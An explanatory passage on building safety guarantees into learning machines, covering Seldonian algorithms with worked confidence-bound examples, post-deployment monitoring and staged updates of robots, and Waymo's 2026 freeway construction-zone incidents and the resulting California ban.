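In most projects, one team trains a policy and then somebody tests it. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, built the test into the training algorithm. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user states what behaviour is unwanted and what probability of getting it is tolerable, and the algorithm must satisfy

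Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

D is the data, a(D) is the policy that algorithm a produces from them, and g is a measure of the unwanted behaviour that is positive when there is too much of it. δ is the tolerated probability that unlucky data lead the algorithm to return an unacceptable policy. The user sets a separate limit, within g, on how often an acceptable policy may break a vase.

The algorithm has three steps:

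1. It divides the data into two parts.
2. It uses the first part to choose a candidate policy that should do the task well and is likely to pass the test.
3. It uses the second part to calculate a bound on the unwanted behaviour. If the bound is acceptable, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

The division matters because a search through thousands of policies will turn up some that look safe by luck. The held-out data played no part in choosing the policy, so they give a fair test.

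Suppose the owner accepts a collision on 5% of trips, and δ is 0.05. In 300 held-out trips, the candidate causes 6 collisions, or 2%. Hoeffding's inequality, one of the tools that Thomas and colleagues use, adds a margin of

√( ln(1/δ) / 2n ) = √( 3.0 / 600 ) ≈ 0.07,

so the bound is about 9% and the algorithm returns no solution. With 40 collisions in 2,000 trips the rate is the same, but the margin shrinks to 2.7 percentage points and the candidate passes. The exact binomial bound would be about 4% after 300 trips, so it would have let the candidate through. Hoeffding's inequality needs more data because it also works for graded harm, such as damage on a scale from 0 to 1.

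For reinforcement learning, the algorithm uses records of the current policy and returns a new one only if those records give enough confidence that the unwanted behaviour will not increase. This avoids running an untested policy, which is valuable when a mistake could hurt someone. But the new policy is judged only against the old one, so if the arm now breaks a vase on one trip in five, a replacement that does the same is acceptable. If the algorithm finds no solution, the arm keeps its old policy.

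Thomas and colleagues tested this on a simulated insulin calculator for people with type 1 diabetes, where the unwanted behaviour was dangerously low blood sugar. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised it. The Seldonian algorithm never proposed such a policy in 200 trials, and could improve on the original policy with one to five months of data. The researchers present this as a proof of principle that is not ready for patients.

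The user does not need to know what causes the unwanted behaviour. According to UMass' *AI Safety*, a page about the method, labelling the records in which something bad happened is enough. A person could do that for spilled drinks by watching videos. But the user must recognise the effect and think to label it, and Thomas and colleagues state that their framework does not address behaviour "the user never considered". The guarantee also assumes that future situations resemble the recorded ones.

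### Watching the robot at work

No test covers every home, so some effects will be discovered only after the robot is in use. Operators can arrange to find them early.

Collisions are often too rare to be a good warning. An arm that makes 100 trips a day and hits something on one trip in 1,000 has a collision about every ten days. If its constraint layer corrects a command on one trip in 20, the operator sees about five corrections a day. If both rates doubled, the operator would notice the extra corrections within a week or two but could take months to notice the extra collisions. A monitor can count corrections, emergency stops and human takeovers, and halt the robot if the count jumps. The way it halts has to suit the machine, since a car on a freeway can't simply stop in its lane.

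An incident log also needs a record of how much the robot worked. Ten broken glasses in a month are alarming after 100 trips but less so after 100,000. American companies with driverless cars must report their crashes but not the distance they drive. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* explains that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, could calculate Waymo's crash rate only because the company voluntarily publishes its mileage. European law will require makers of some learning machines to record safety-related decisions, but operators have good reason to log harmless oddities too.

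After every update, the operator should repeat the full test and add each past incident to it as a new case. Releasing updates gradually also helps. If a company updates 1,000 robots at once and each makes 100 trips a day, a fault that causes harm on one trip in 10,000 will do so about ten times on the first day. If it updates only ten robots first, it would expect one such event every ten days, and could withdraw the update before it reached the others. However, the fault may take weeks to appear in so few robots.

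### Waymo's cars on the freeway

Waymo's driverless taxis have been through more real-world testing than any household robot. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* reports Waymo's own analysis, which found that in five metropolitan areas the taxis were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. An independent study by the insurers' institute, covering about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, found 81% fewer injury crashes.

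On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned the cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo said the encounters with construction zones involved no injuries or collisions.

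The good average is consistent with the bad behaviour. The 82% figure covers only city streets, not freeways. It also counts injuries, so it does not change when a car drives through a closure and endangers the workers inside without hitting anyone, just as a robot's success rate does not change when it breaks a vase.

The hazard was foreseeable. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that when the freeway service began in November 2025, a Waymo engineering director said that construction and police activity can be different on freeways. But the company had not ruled out that its cars would drive into construction zones, and they did so repeatedly in the spring of 2026. Waymo paused freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone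 incidents*, and the cars returned to freeways in July. The November incidents therefore happened after the company had identified the problem, changed the software and put the cars back into service.

CBS News lists other unwanted behaviour that emerged in use, including cars that passed school buses with their red lights flashing, which led to a recall in December 2025, and cars that drove into flooded streets. Such situations are a tiny part of all driving, so a car that handles them badly can still have an excellent overall record. Testers have to count these encounters separately to detect the problem before release.

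The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. It is continuing freeway tests outside California with trained staff behind the wheel. To be 95% confident that a car will enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 independent encounters with closures in which its cars never entered one. If it changed the software in the meantime, it would have to restart the count.
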